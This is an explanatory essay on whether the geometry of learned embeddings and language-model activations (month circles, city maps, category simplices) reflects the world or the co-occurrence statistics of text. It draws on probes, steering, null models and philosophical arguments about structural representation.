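# Does the geometry of learned embeddings reflect the world or the training data?

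## What embeddings are and what their geometry seems to show

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network uses to represent an item such as a word or a place name. The numbers can serve as coordinates, so each item in a vocabulary becomes a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The network learns these coordinates by training on a task such as predicting the next word, and the points often form a pattern that people recognise. For example, the months lie in calendar order around a loop, and a simple formula turns the vectors for cities into rough latitudes and longitudes.

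Researchers disagree about what such a match shows. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, take the city result as evidence that language models learn representations of the real world, and not only superficial statistics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the same kinds of shape to regularities in how often words occur together in text. Text is largely about the world, so both could be right, and the question is hard to settle by looking at the shapes alone.

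### From a word to a vector

The simplest way to turn a word into a vector is to count its neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate the method with a window of four words on either side of the target word. Some of their counts from Wikipedia look like this:

| | computer | data | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 | 25 |
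| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a vector. The two fruits have their large numbers in the same columns, and so do "digital" and "information", although the counting program had no information about fruit or computing. Linguists proposed in the 1950s that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The method relies on this idea, called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin's example is "ongchoi". A reader who has never seen the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts.

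A full count vector has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and most entries are zero. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe produce much shorter vectors with few zeros. Both rely on co-occurrence statistics, which measure how often pairs of words appear near each other. Word2vec starts with random numbers and adjusts its vectors as it passes through a body of text, so that they better predict which words appear near each other. GloVe fits its vectors to a table of these counts. The versions that Barenholtz (2026) used in *World Properties without World Models* have 300 numbers per word, and the word2vec vectors were trained on about 100 billion words of news.

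These embeddings are static, so each word has one fixed vector in every sentence. Barenholtz's example is the word "sharp", whose vector is identical whether the word describes a pain or a suit.

A language model also begins with a lookup table. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up one vector for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more according to the textbook's chapter on *Transformers*, the design behind current language models. Each layer computes a new vector at every position and mixes in information from other positions, so "bank" after "river" soon has a different vector from "bank" after "savings". After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token.

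An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer and one position while it processes a particular input. A language model therefore has no single vector for Paris. To study the geometry of its activations, a researcher has to choose a layer, a position and a sentence, or average over many sentences. Gurnee and Tegmark used the activation at the last token of each place name. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied the days of the week in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked a model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer. Their vector for "Wednesday" is therefore an average over questions that may never mention Wednesday.

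### Distance, angle and direction

The vectors a = (2, 1), b = (4, 2) and c = (1, 2) are enough to show what "geometry" means here.

The distance between two vectors is the length of the straight line between their points, which we can calculate with Pythagoras' theorem. The distance from a to b is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, and the distance from a to c is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. By this measure, c is closer to a than b is.

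Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of two vectors and compares only their directions. It is their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. For a and b the result is (2×4 + 1×2) / (√5 × √20) = 1, the highest possible value, because b is twice a and so points in the same direction. For a and c it is (2×1 + 1×2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. By cosine similarity, b is therefore closer to a, although c is closer by distance. Which vectors count as neighbours can thus depend on the measure used.

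Subtracting one vector from another gives a direction. The step from a to c is c − a = (−1, 1), one unit left and one unit up. Taking the same step from b leads to (3, 3), and the four points a, b, (3, 3) and c are the corners of a parallelogram. A direction can also serve as a scale. The dot products of a, b and c with (1, 1) are 3, 6 and 3, so a and c have the same value on this scale although they are different points. When researchers claim that a network represents a property "as a direction", they may mean that adding a certain vector changes the property, or that a dot product with a certain vector measures it.

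### Ways to look at vectors and ways to change them

Activations in the smallest Llama-2 model have 4,096 dimensions, too many to visualize directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors spreads out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. A plot against two of these principal components is a flat projection of the vectors, so it can hide a bend that lies along the other directions.

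A linear probe predicts a property that the researcher already knows, such as a city's latitude, from the city's vector. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. A fitting procedure chooses the weights that best reproduce the known latitudes, and the researcher then tests them on cities left out of the fitting. The usual score is R², the share of the variance that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and a negative score is worse than that.

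In this literature, a manifold is a smooth curve or surface on which the vectors for a set of related items lie. A loop is a one-dimensional manifold because one number is enough to specify a position on it, even when the loop winds through many dimensions of the surrounding space.

PCA and probes only read a network's activations, while steering and activation patching change them. In steering, the researcher moves an activation along a chosen line or curve while the network is running and records how the output changes. The route matters because a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle of the weekday loop, while a path along the loop passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. Activation patching copies all or part of an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a model is asked which day comes two days after Monday, and the researcher pastes in an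 activation from the same question about Friday. If the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday, the pasted activation carried the starting day.

### The shapes that researchers have found

The first famous shape was the parallelogram. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". In the toy example above, a, b and c could stand for man, king and woman, and the fourth corner for queen. The word2vec paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), built a large test set of such analogies.

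The pattern is real but less consistent than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but less than 30% on a larger one. The test also has a problem. The step from France to London may point in much the same direction as the one from China to Ottawa, merely because countries lie in one region of the space and cities in another. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) therefore measured this general country-to-city offset separately from the regularity of correctly matched pairs such as France and Paris. They judged the standard test flawed but still found that several popular embeddings encode linguistic regularities.

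Later work found circles in language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few reusable vectors. Some groups of these vectors produced points that lay on a circle, with the days of the week or the months of the year in order. The circle usually shows best in the second and third principal components. The first tracks how strongly the feature is present, so the whole figure is more like a cone. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, replotted Mistral's days and months in three dimensions and found that the loops also weave up and down, which the flat plot hides. Karkada and colleagues found the month loop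 in static embeddings trained on Wikipedia too.

Years, which do not repeat, lie on an open curve. When Modell and colleagues ranked GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999 by position along the curve, the rank correlation with the true order was above 0.99. The curve is far from straight and ripples through several dimensions.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 place names from around the world through the Llama-2 models and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. On places left out of the fitting, the probe for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91. The R² was only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of them obscure. A similar probe recovered the year in which historical figures died, with an R² of 0.84. Barenholtz tested how much of this static embeddings can match, using the same places and people.

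Researchers have since found more examples. Modell and colleagues found colour names arranged around a loop in the order of the colour wheel, and Wurgaft and colleagues found letters and people's ages on open curves in Llama 3.1 8B. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that whole numbers lie on a helix (a coil) with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the running count of characters in a line of text along a curve.

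The night sky is one of the newest cases. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models prompts about what lies close to each of 188 stars, constellations and galaxies. In six of the models, a linear fit could place the objects on a sphere with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees at best, roughly the radius of a constellation. With general prompts about the same objects, the sphere almost vanished from the leading principal components.

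The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose activations yielded a poor map of the sky. Yet when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked this model for coordinates directly, it placed over 70% of the objects to within one degree. Conversely, *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports that in OLMo-2-7B, the geometry of months and numbers forms during training long before the model can step from one month or number to the next. A recognisable shape is therefore a poor guide by itself to what a model can do.

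### From the world to the vectors

A language model trained only on text is never exposed to winter itself, so any connection between its vectors and winter comes through several intermediate steps.

The first link runs from the world to text. People ski when there is snow, and write about it. Descriptions of places in one region share words for weather, language and culture, and biographies of contemporaries share the vocabulary of an era, as Barenholtz notes. The second link runs from text to its statistics. In an example from Karkada and colleagues, "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" shows the opposite pattern. Because common words appear near everything, researchers often replace raw counts with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often chance predicts they would. The last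 link is training, which turns the statistics into vectors. Word2vec and GloVe learn only from co-occurrence, so months that appear near similar words receive similar vectors. Karkada and colleagues derive the loop mathematically from this fact. A language model can also learn from word order and long stretches of text, but its training data contains the same pairwise statistics.

Structure can enter at any of these links. The cycle of the seasons comes from the Earth's orbit, while the seven-day week is a human convention, so a circle of weekdays reflects how people arrange their lives and write about them. Some structure, or distortion of it, comes only from the language. "May" is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out of one of their plots of the months. They found that in language models the circle of months grows rounder from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that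 "May" means the month. The choice of window determines which words count as neighbours. Training also affects the structure, because compressing the statistics into fewer dimensions keeps the strongest patterns and drops weaker ones. When Karkada and colleagues compared vectors for the US states, word embeddings with fewer dimensions reflected the geography more faithfully.

The researcher's analysis can also add structure that the vectors lack, for example by choosing the two principal components in which a circle looks clearest or by drawing a smooth curve through a handful of points. The weekday "ring" in Llama-3.1-8B is a curve fitted through seven averages. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) checked tens of thousands of excerpts of ordinary text and found that the activations formed seven clusters, with the arcs between them empty.

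Probes carry a similar risk, which Gurnee and Tegmark raised about their own map. Suppose a model stores only which country each place is in. A probe could still give each country a weight equal to its average latitude, and every city would appear near the middle of the right country. The layout of the map would then come from the latitudes the researcher supplied, not from the model.

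## Stating the claim so that evidence could count against it

A claim such as "the geometry of the months reflects the calendar" is hard to test because it has at least three meanings. It could mean that a formula can recover the order of the months from their vectors, that months close together in the year have vectors that are close together, or that the network relies on this arrangement when it answers a question about dates.

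### Decoding, distance and use

The decoding claim is that a simple model, usually a linear probe, can predict the relation from the vectors of items it was not fitted on. The distance claim is that the distances or angles between the vectors match the relation without any fitting. The use claim is that the network's later computations depend on the arrangement of the vectors, so changing the arrangement produces a matching change in the output.

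Suppose three towns lie along a road at kilometres 0, 1 and 2, and a network gives them the vectors (0, 0), (1, 10) and (2, 0). The first number in each vector is the town's position, so a probe can recover it perfectly. But the distances between the vectors are badly wrong. The towns at the two ends are 2 units apart, while the middle town is √(1² + 10²), or about 10, units from each of them. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for latitude and longitude therefore don't show whether nearby cities have nearby vectors. The claim that distances match is stronger than the claim that positions can be recovered, because a linear formula could always recover the positions if the distances matched exactly.

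Neither claim implies that the model uses the geometry. A model could have its months in a perfect circle and still answer "which month follows March?" from a stored association between March and April. The philosopher Nicholas Shea makes the same point about brains in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Similar objects often produce similar patterns of neural activity, and the similarity may predict reaction times, but that does not show that the brain computes with it. A model could also use the geometry without the distances matching. In the road example, a network could compare positions using the first number and ignore the second.

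A different result would count against each claim. The decoding claim fails if the probe does no better on held-out items than it does with shuffled labels. The distance claim fails if items that are close in reality are no closer together in the vector space than other items. The use claim fails if researchers disturb the arrangement and the model's answers do not change to match.

### Four explanations and their predictions

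Even a clear match can have several causes:

- Relations in the world: the vectors follow the way things really are, as far as the text as a whole allows anyone to infer it.
- Regularities in text: the vectors follow which words keep company with which. They resemble the world only because writers use similar words for neighbouring places or months.
- The training process: the objective, the design of the network or the number of dimensions creates the shape or smooths it.
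- The analysis or intervention: the researcher's method creates the match, for instance through the choice of a projection or by pushing the network into an unusual state.

These causes can combine, and they probably do for the month circle. The table shows what we would expect to see if each cause acted alone.

| Test | Relations in the world | Regularities in text | Training process | Analysis or intervention |
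|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis with random vectors or shuffled labels | Match disappears | Match disappears | Match disappears | Match remains |
| Predict the layout from co-occurrence statistics | Prediction fails where word associations mislead | Prediction succeeds, oddities included | Prediction also needs the details of training | Statistics add nothing to the prediction |
| Compare with static embeddings of the same items | Language model does clearly better, above all in fine detail | Static embeddings capture much of the match | Result varies with the method, even on the same text | All vectors score alike, random ones included |
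| Change the co-occurrence statistics and retrain | Shape survives if other passages still convey the facts | Shape changes with the statistics | Shape stays | Shape stays |
| Find items for which word associations and facts disagree | Vector fits the facts | Vector fits the associations | Vector fits neither in particular | Result depends on the researcher's choices |
| Move an activation along the shape | Output moves to neighbouring items | Output moves to neighbouring items | No firm prediction | No orderly change, or one that the method forces |
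| Repeat the intervention with controls | Effect is specific to the shape | Effect is specific to the shape | No firm prediction | Controls have the same effect |

The columns for the world and for text are identical in the last two rows. A network can use a map it learned entirely from word associations, so a successful intervention supports the use claim without showing where the map came from. Comparing a language model with static embeddings does not settle the map's origin either. Barenholtz notes that when the language model does better, the advantage could come from a richer record of word associations or from something of a different kind. The row on disagreement separates the two explanations most directly.

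### Why the choice is not simply world or data

Retraining a text-only network on the same text from the same starting weights would produce the same vectors even if the world had changed. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the geometry reflects the world *instead of* the data.

Text also connects embeddings to the world only loosely. Williams points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) that people often write about things that are absent, past, imaginary or false, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

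But text contains more than one kind of information. It shows which words tend to occur near "Perth", and it also contains statements, timetables and travel stories from which a careful reader could work out where Perth is. These usually agree, so the useful question is whether the vectors match the word co-occurrences or the inferred location when the two differ.

### The argument from compression

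One argument holds that a network must model what the text is about to predict it well. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) notes that most language models can memorise only a small fraction of their training data and must guess the rest. Søgaard argues that a model of the world makes good guessing possible. A reader called whestler applied the idea to geography in a comment on *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024), which describes a probe that placed landmarks on a globe from the activations of Llama 3 8B, with an average error of 535 miles. According to whestler, the simplest model that predicts data shaped by reality will look like reality, and it can supply distances between places that the text never mentions together.

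A table of the distances between 1,000 cities has 499,500 entries, while a map of the same cities needs only 2,000 coordinates. If a network has to predict text that depends on those distances, storing the map takes much less capacity than storing the table.

But word distributions can be compressed too. One set of GloVe vectors that Barenholtz used covers 400,000 words, which form about 80 billion pairs. At 300 numbers per word, the vectors summarise the statistics of these pairs in 120 million numbers. Two other commenters on jacob_drori's post, gabrielrecc and gwern, replied that much simpler models already yield similar knowledge, because nearby places have related associations. Even two villages that never appear together can have similar vectors because both appear near "fjord" and "Bergen".

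Compression therefore pushes a network toward some compact structure, which may or may not be a map of the facts. The disagreement is also partly about what "world model" means. Søgaard counts any broad network of concepts whose relations people can interpret, such as the dictionary-like database WordNet. That is a much weaker requirement than a map that stays correct when word associations are misleading.

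### A city in the wrong place

Suppose someone rewrote a training corpus so that Marseille lay on the Baltic coast, changing every passage to match, including the weather, food, street names, ferry routes and coordinates. A network trained on this corpus would presumably place Marseille near Gdańsk, and so would a person who had learned geography only from the same texts. This would confirm that the network learns from text, but it would be little evidence of what the network extracts from text, because the word associations and the described facts changed together.

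If someone edited the training text to change only the statements of location, Marseille might become "a port on the Baltic" while the fish stew, the mistral and the French street names remained. Embeddings that depend on which words appear together would still place Marseille in the south of France, while embeddings that depend on what the text describes would place it on the Baltic. The correct location on a real map would then be evidence for the shallower explanation, word co-occurrence, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to what the embeddings reflect.

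In a third corpus, the forger surrounds Marseille with mentions of amber, herring and Polish surnames, but leaves accurate rail times to Lyon, Nice and Barcelona. If the embedding still placed Marseille in the south of France, that would be good evidence that the network combines what the text implies about distance. The forger must also balance how often "Marseille" appears with each city's name, since a rail time to Lyon puts "Marseille" next to "Lyon". Sentences such as "Marseille is nowhere near Gdańsk" help, because they make the two names occur together more often while denying that the cities are close.

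Barenholtz calls for tests of this kind, with items whose described place or date differs from what their names and neighbouring words suggest. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) sets a similar condition for representation in general, that the system's operations should track content even where it differs from what word statistics suggest. Real text is sometimes wrong about the world, so researchers do not always need to fabricate a corpus.

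### Some match always exists

A much older objection applies to any claim that two things share a structure. Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we can know only the structure of the physical world, not its intrinsic qualities. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that we would then know almost nothing about the world.

Newman defined two systems as having the same structure if we can pair their members one to one, so that two members of the first stand in relation R exactly when their partners stand in relation S. For example, we can draw a dot for each person in a group and join the dots of people who know each other. The drawing then has the same structure as the group, even though dots don't resemble people.

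A structural match is too easy to find when we may choose the relation freely. If we label twelve pebbles January to December in any order, and call two pebbles "linked" when their labels are neighbouring months, the pebbles have exactly the structure of the calendar under this relation. The match depends only on there being twelve pebbles. The blog post *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma* (2013) gives the general result that we can use a one-to-one mapping to copy a structure's relations onto any large enough set.

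Excluding "linked" because it is not a real relation doesn't solve the problem, as Newman showed with a counterexample. Suppose that one of four objects must stand in some relation to each of the other three. If we name the objects a, α, β and γ, then the first has a name from a different alphabet than each of the others. This is a real relation, although a trivial one. Admitting only "important" relations wouldn't help either, because if we know nothing about the relations except which objects they connect, we cannot rank their importance.

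A linear probe on 4,096-dimensional activations has 4,096 adjustable weights, but the twelve months give it only twelve equations to satisfy. Unless one month's vector is a weighted sum of the others, some set of weights will fit any twelve numbers exactly, whether they are the calendar order or random. A perfect fit on the same months used to fit the probe is therefore no evidence that the activations encode calendar order.

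Choosing among plots can have a similar effect. Seven points around a centre can fall in 360 different circular orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so a plot of seven random points has a 1 in 360 chance of showing the days of the week in order. A researcher who looks at ten projections in each of 32 layers sees 320 plots, and would have a 59% chance of finding at least one in order by luck if the plots were independent. The real figure is lower because layers resemble one another. The twelve months have about 20 million possible orders, so the same search would almost never succeed by luck.

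### Fixing the relation in advance

Newman's own paper contains the first remedy. A statement about structure is informative when it concerns a relation we have already specified. Lutz (2017) draws a related distinction in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* If we know only that some suitable relations exist, we know no more than the number of objects, but knowledge that singles out a structure is far from trivial, even though it does not identify the objects.

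Søgaard argues that language models escape Newman's objection because the measure of closeness, cosine similarity, is fixed. The argument holds for the distance claim if the researcher chose the measure beforehand. It is less convincing for a probe, because the researcher fits the probe's weights to the answer. Fixing the measure also leaves the layer, the prompt and the set of items open. To make a claim that could fail, the researcher would have to specify all of these before seeing the result. For example, the researcher could predict that at layer 20, the cosine similarity between months falls as they lie further apart in the year.

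### Requiring that the system use the match

Shea offers the other common remedy. Before the Survey of India drew its maps, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already matched the towns and rivers of India under some pairing. The maps were still an achievement because people can easily use distances on paper, and those distances match distances on the ground that mattered to the colonial government.

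Shea calls a match exploitable if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among its internal states and the corresponding relation in the world matters for the system's tasks. The match gives those states their content only if it also helps explain how the system succeeds, without relying on some further match.

Shea's main example is the rat hippocampus, where certain cells fire at particular locations and cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one another. Current evidence suggests that rats activate these cells in sequence before they move, which would let them pick a short route. The match between the cells' links and the distances between places would then help to explain how the rat reaches its food.

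Vervet monkeys illustrate the opposite case. They have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We can rank these calls by how high off the ground each predator usually is, so they can be matched to height. But a monkey recognizes each call by its sound and responds without comparing it with the others, so it doesn't use the ranking to escape.

Williams applies this condition to language models and finds that the words "without relying on some further match" matter most. Suppose a model's colour vectors match the similarities among real colours. The model may succeed because the vectors match the statistics of colour *words*, and these statistics happen to resemble the colours. The match with the colours would then be a side effect, even if an intervention showed that the model uses its colour vectors.

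The evidence also depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" is then wrong about the capital but right about the most likely next word. Williams argues that the standard to apply depends on how the model was trained. Initial training rewards likely words, so likelihood is the standard for a model with no further training. Later training on human ratings can reward true answers because they are true.

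This can be tested with capital cities. "Sydney" probably occurs with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, and "Lagos" with "Nigeria" more often than "Abuja" does, even though Canberra and Abuja are the capitals. A researcher could shift a model's activations towards the real pattern of capitals or towards the pattern in the word statistics, and compare which shift improves performance more. The test requires the two patterns to differ somewhere, because otherwise the researcher could not change one without changing the other.

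Søgaard thinks that language models already meet Shea's condition, citing studies in which models perform better the more closely their geometry matches that of other languages or of knowledge bases. These studies are relevant to whether models use their geometry, but they do not vary its match with the world separately from its match with text. Søgaard also argues against treating training history as decisive. If further training happened to change none of a model's weights, the networks before and after would be identical but would count as having different capacities. Experimenters can avoid taking sides by scoring both truth and likelihood.

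### Whether the models refer to anything

Philosophers also dispute whether a model trained only on text can refer to things outside text. Williams retells a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. The octopus has no experience of coconuts, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot grasp what the word "coconut" means. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly holds that models learn patterns in how people write about the world and have no access to the world itself.

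Others think that structure can be enough for reference, which would make the geometry direct evidence of reference. A rival account ties reference to chains of communication. A man is called James because his parents gave him the name and other people picked it up, whatever he is like. On this account, a model trained on the forged corpus could still refer to Marseille, and its statements about the Baltic port would be false statements about the real city. Measuring distances between vectors could then not settle whether the model refers.

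The dispute also raises the question of what a geometry should match. Søgaard distinguishes reference to the world itself from a weaker kind, reference to some representation of the world. Experiments compare vectors with tables of coordinates, calendars and colour charts, all of which people made. This hardly matters for coordinates, because surveyors can check them. But a colour chart that arranges colours by how similar they look describes human vision as well as light. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that agreement between different kinds of data does not remove the problem. Pictures of dragons and recordings of their roars could share a geometry even though dragons do not exist.

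## Measuring the match and ruling out shapes that the analysis creates

A researcher can test the distance claim by comparing a table of distances between vectors with a table of distances between the things they represent. The resulting score means little until we know what score the same procedure gives for vectors that lack the structure.

### From vectors to a score

The researcher first chooses the items, the layer and position to take the vectors from, and the measure of distance. The n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has two distances, one between its vectors and a known one measured in units such as kilometres or months. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, correlates the two lists of distances. Because the method compares only distances, the embedding space and the real-world space can have different numbers of dimensions.

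Suppose a network gives January the vector (0, 2), April (2, 0), July (0, −1) and October (−2, 0).

| Pair | Months apart | Distance between vectors |
|---|---|---|
| January–April | 3 | 2.83 |
| January–July | 6 | 3.00 |
| January–October | 3 | 2.83 |
| April–July | 3 | 2.24 |
| April–October | 6 | 4.00 |
| July–October | 3 | 2.24 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.77. The usual formula for its significance doesn't apply because the six distances are not independent. Moving January, for example, changes three of them. Instead, the researcher shuffles the month names among the vectors, recalculates the correlation each time, and counts how often it is at least 0.77.

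Four names can be assigned in 24 ways. Eight of these keep January opposite July and April opposite October, so they give 0.77 again, while the other 16 give −0.39. The p-value is therefore 8/24, or one third, and it would be the same even if the points formed a perfect square. Evenly spaced items on a circle can reach a p-value below 0.05 only if there are at least six, because five items have 12 distinct circular orders and six have 60. For larger sets, researchers use a random sample of the possible shuffles.

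Procrustes analysis compares positions instead of distances. It shifts, rotates, reflects and uniformly resizes one set of points to fit another as closely as possible, then measures the squared distance that remains between them. With the four months in calendar order, the best-fitting square is centred at (0, 0.25), has corners 1.75 from its centre, and leaves 4% of the vectors' squared spread unexplained. If we swap April and July on the square, the best fit leaves 67% unexplained. Unlike a linear probe, Procrustes analysis cannot stretch one direction more than another, so it cannot correct a badly distorted layout.

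### When measures of closeness disagree

If every vector has length 1, cosine similarity, straight-line distance and arc length along the sphere all rank pairs of vectors from closest to farthest in the same order, as *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) points out. For two vectors separated by an angle θ, the squared straight-line distance is 2(1 − cos θ) and the arc length is θ, so both distances increase as cosine similarity falls.

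When months are evenly spaced around a circle, the straight-line distance between two months is not proportional to the number of months between them. July is twice as many months from January as April is, but on a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance from January is 2 for July and 1.41 for April. Even for a perfect circle, the correlation between straight-line distance and months apart is therefore slightly below 1. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, would be exactly 1.

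Cosine similarity also depends on where the origin is. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding 10 to every coordinate raises their cosine to 0.995 without changing the distance between them, so researchers often subtract the mean vector before they compare angles.

When a curve winds, the point that is closer in a straight line can be farther along the curve. Suppose the whole numbers lie on a coil of radius 1 that completes a turn every ten numbers and rises by 0.1 per number. In a straight line, 10 is 1 unit from 0 and 5 is about 2.06 units from 0, but along the coil 10 is twice as far from 0 as 5 is. Straight-line distance mostly reflects the last digit, while distance along the coil reflects the difference between the numbers, so the claim has to specify which distance it concerns.

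Researchers usually estimate distance along a manifold by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the short steps. This works only if there are points along the way, and Gupta and colleagues found none between the days of the week.

A few coordinates can also dominate the result. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reported that in the later layers of several language models, one to five coordinates drove nearly all the variation in cosine similarity. In layer 12 of XLNet, an early transformer, cosines computed after removing just one coordinate accounted for only 3% of the variance in the original cosines. An analysis is therefore worth repeating without the largest coordinates.

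### Rescaling that leaves the predictions unchanged

Some training methods do not fix the angles between vectors. In a simple recommender system, the predicted score for a film is the dot product of a user's vector and the film's vector. For a user at (3, 1), the films (1, 1) and (1, −1) have predicted scores of 4 and 2, and the cosine between the films is 0. Doubling the first coordinate of every film and halving the first coordinate of every user moves the user to (1.5, 1) and the films to (2, 1) and (2, −1). The scores stay 4 and 2, but the cosine between the films becomes 0.6. Halving the films' first coordinate and doubling the users' instead makes the cosine −0.6.

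Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that under one common training objective, every such rescaling is an equally good solution. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one of these rescalings makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. Another common objective penalises large user and item vectors separately. This leaves only one solution apart from rotations, but its cosines are not guaranteed to track similarity of meaning.

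Bouhsine replies that cosine similarity is sound if the network was trained for it. Keeping every vector at length 1 during training generally removes the freedom to rescale. Dividing each vector by its length after training is too late, because the distortion is already in the vectors' directions.

The same issue affects neural networks more widely. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) notes that any invertible linear transformation preserves the information in a set of vectors but can change their cosines. For a language model, it matters where the researcher takes the vectors from, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. The attention mechanism, which mixes information between positions, takes dot products of "query" and "key" vectors. Stretching the keys and shrinking the queries to compensate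 leaves every output unchanged, so the angles among keys are partly arbitrary. This change has no effect on the activations that pass from layer to layer, where researchers usually look for representations of months and cities.

Yao and colleagues accept the possible objection that a trained network's angles are facts about that network, whatever other versions are possible. But they add that anyone who attributes the geometry to more than a single training run has to show that it recurs in others.

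### Choosing what to compare with

A null model keeps some features of the real case and removes others. If the match still appears, the remaining features are enough to produce it.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The whole cloud of vectors | The link between each vector and its item |
| Random vectors | The number of items and dimensions, and the method of analysis | All structure in the vectors |
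| Untrained network | The network's design and the way it splits text into tokens | Everything the network learned |
| Meaningless categories | The trained vectors, and the size and nesting of the categories | Any shared meaning within a category |

The most common control is to shuffle the labels. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses it to check that the principal components of word vectors follow the branches of a taxonomy more closely than expected by chance. But a shuffle destroys every regularity at once. Suppose a network groups cities only by the language of their names. French and Polish names would form separate clusters, and distances between embeddings would correlate with distances on the map far better than after a shuffle. A stricter test shuffles city names only within each language, which keeps the language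 groups and removes the finer geography.

Random vectors are an even weaker baseline, because trained vectors also vary with word frequency, capitalisation and many other properties unrelated to the claim. They are mainly useful for showing what the analysis produces by itself. An untrained network is a better comparison when the items share pieces of text. "New York" and "New Orleans" can have similar activations before any training because both contain the token "New".

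### Right angles and simplices in WordNet

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal", and likewise for other pairs of a broad category and a narrower one. They also found that sibling categories such as mammal, bird and fish form a simplex, which is a triangle for three points, a tetrahedron for four, and so on.

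These results concern the model's unembedding vectors. A language model has one for each token, and it scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector and the final layer's activation. Multiplying all the token vectors by an invertible matrix, and the activations by the inverse of its transpose, would leave every score the same. The model's output therefore doesn't determine the angles between token vectors, just as the film scores don't determine the angles between film vectors.

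Park and colleagues had to choose a version of the space, and they chose one with a "causal inner product". This is a dot product under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles, for example the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes. To estimate it, they whitened the token vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the original vector of token y, E[γ] is the mean over the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the vectors spread in each direction. Whitening moves the mean to zero and rescales the vectors so that they spread equally in all directions.

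The right angles follow from requiring that adding the "animal" vector to an activation makes animal words more likely without favouring dogs over eagles. Adding the vector changes the log-odds of "dog" against "eagle" by its dot product with g(dog) − g(eagle), so this dot product must be zero. Every animal word must then have the same dot product with the "animal" vector. Since the step from "animal" to "mammal" only separates some animals from others, it must be at right angles to "animal".

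Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They fitted one vector per category, using a method that keeps the category's words close together and separates them from other words. The cosine between the parent vector and the step from parent to child was close to zero throughout the hierarchy. LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

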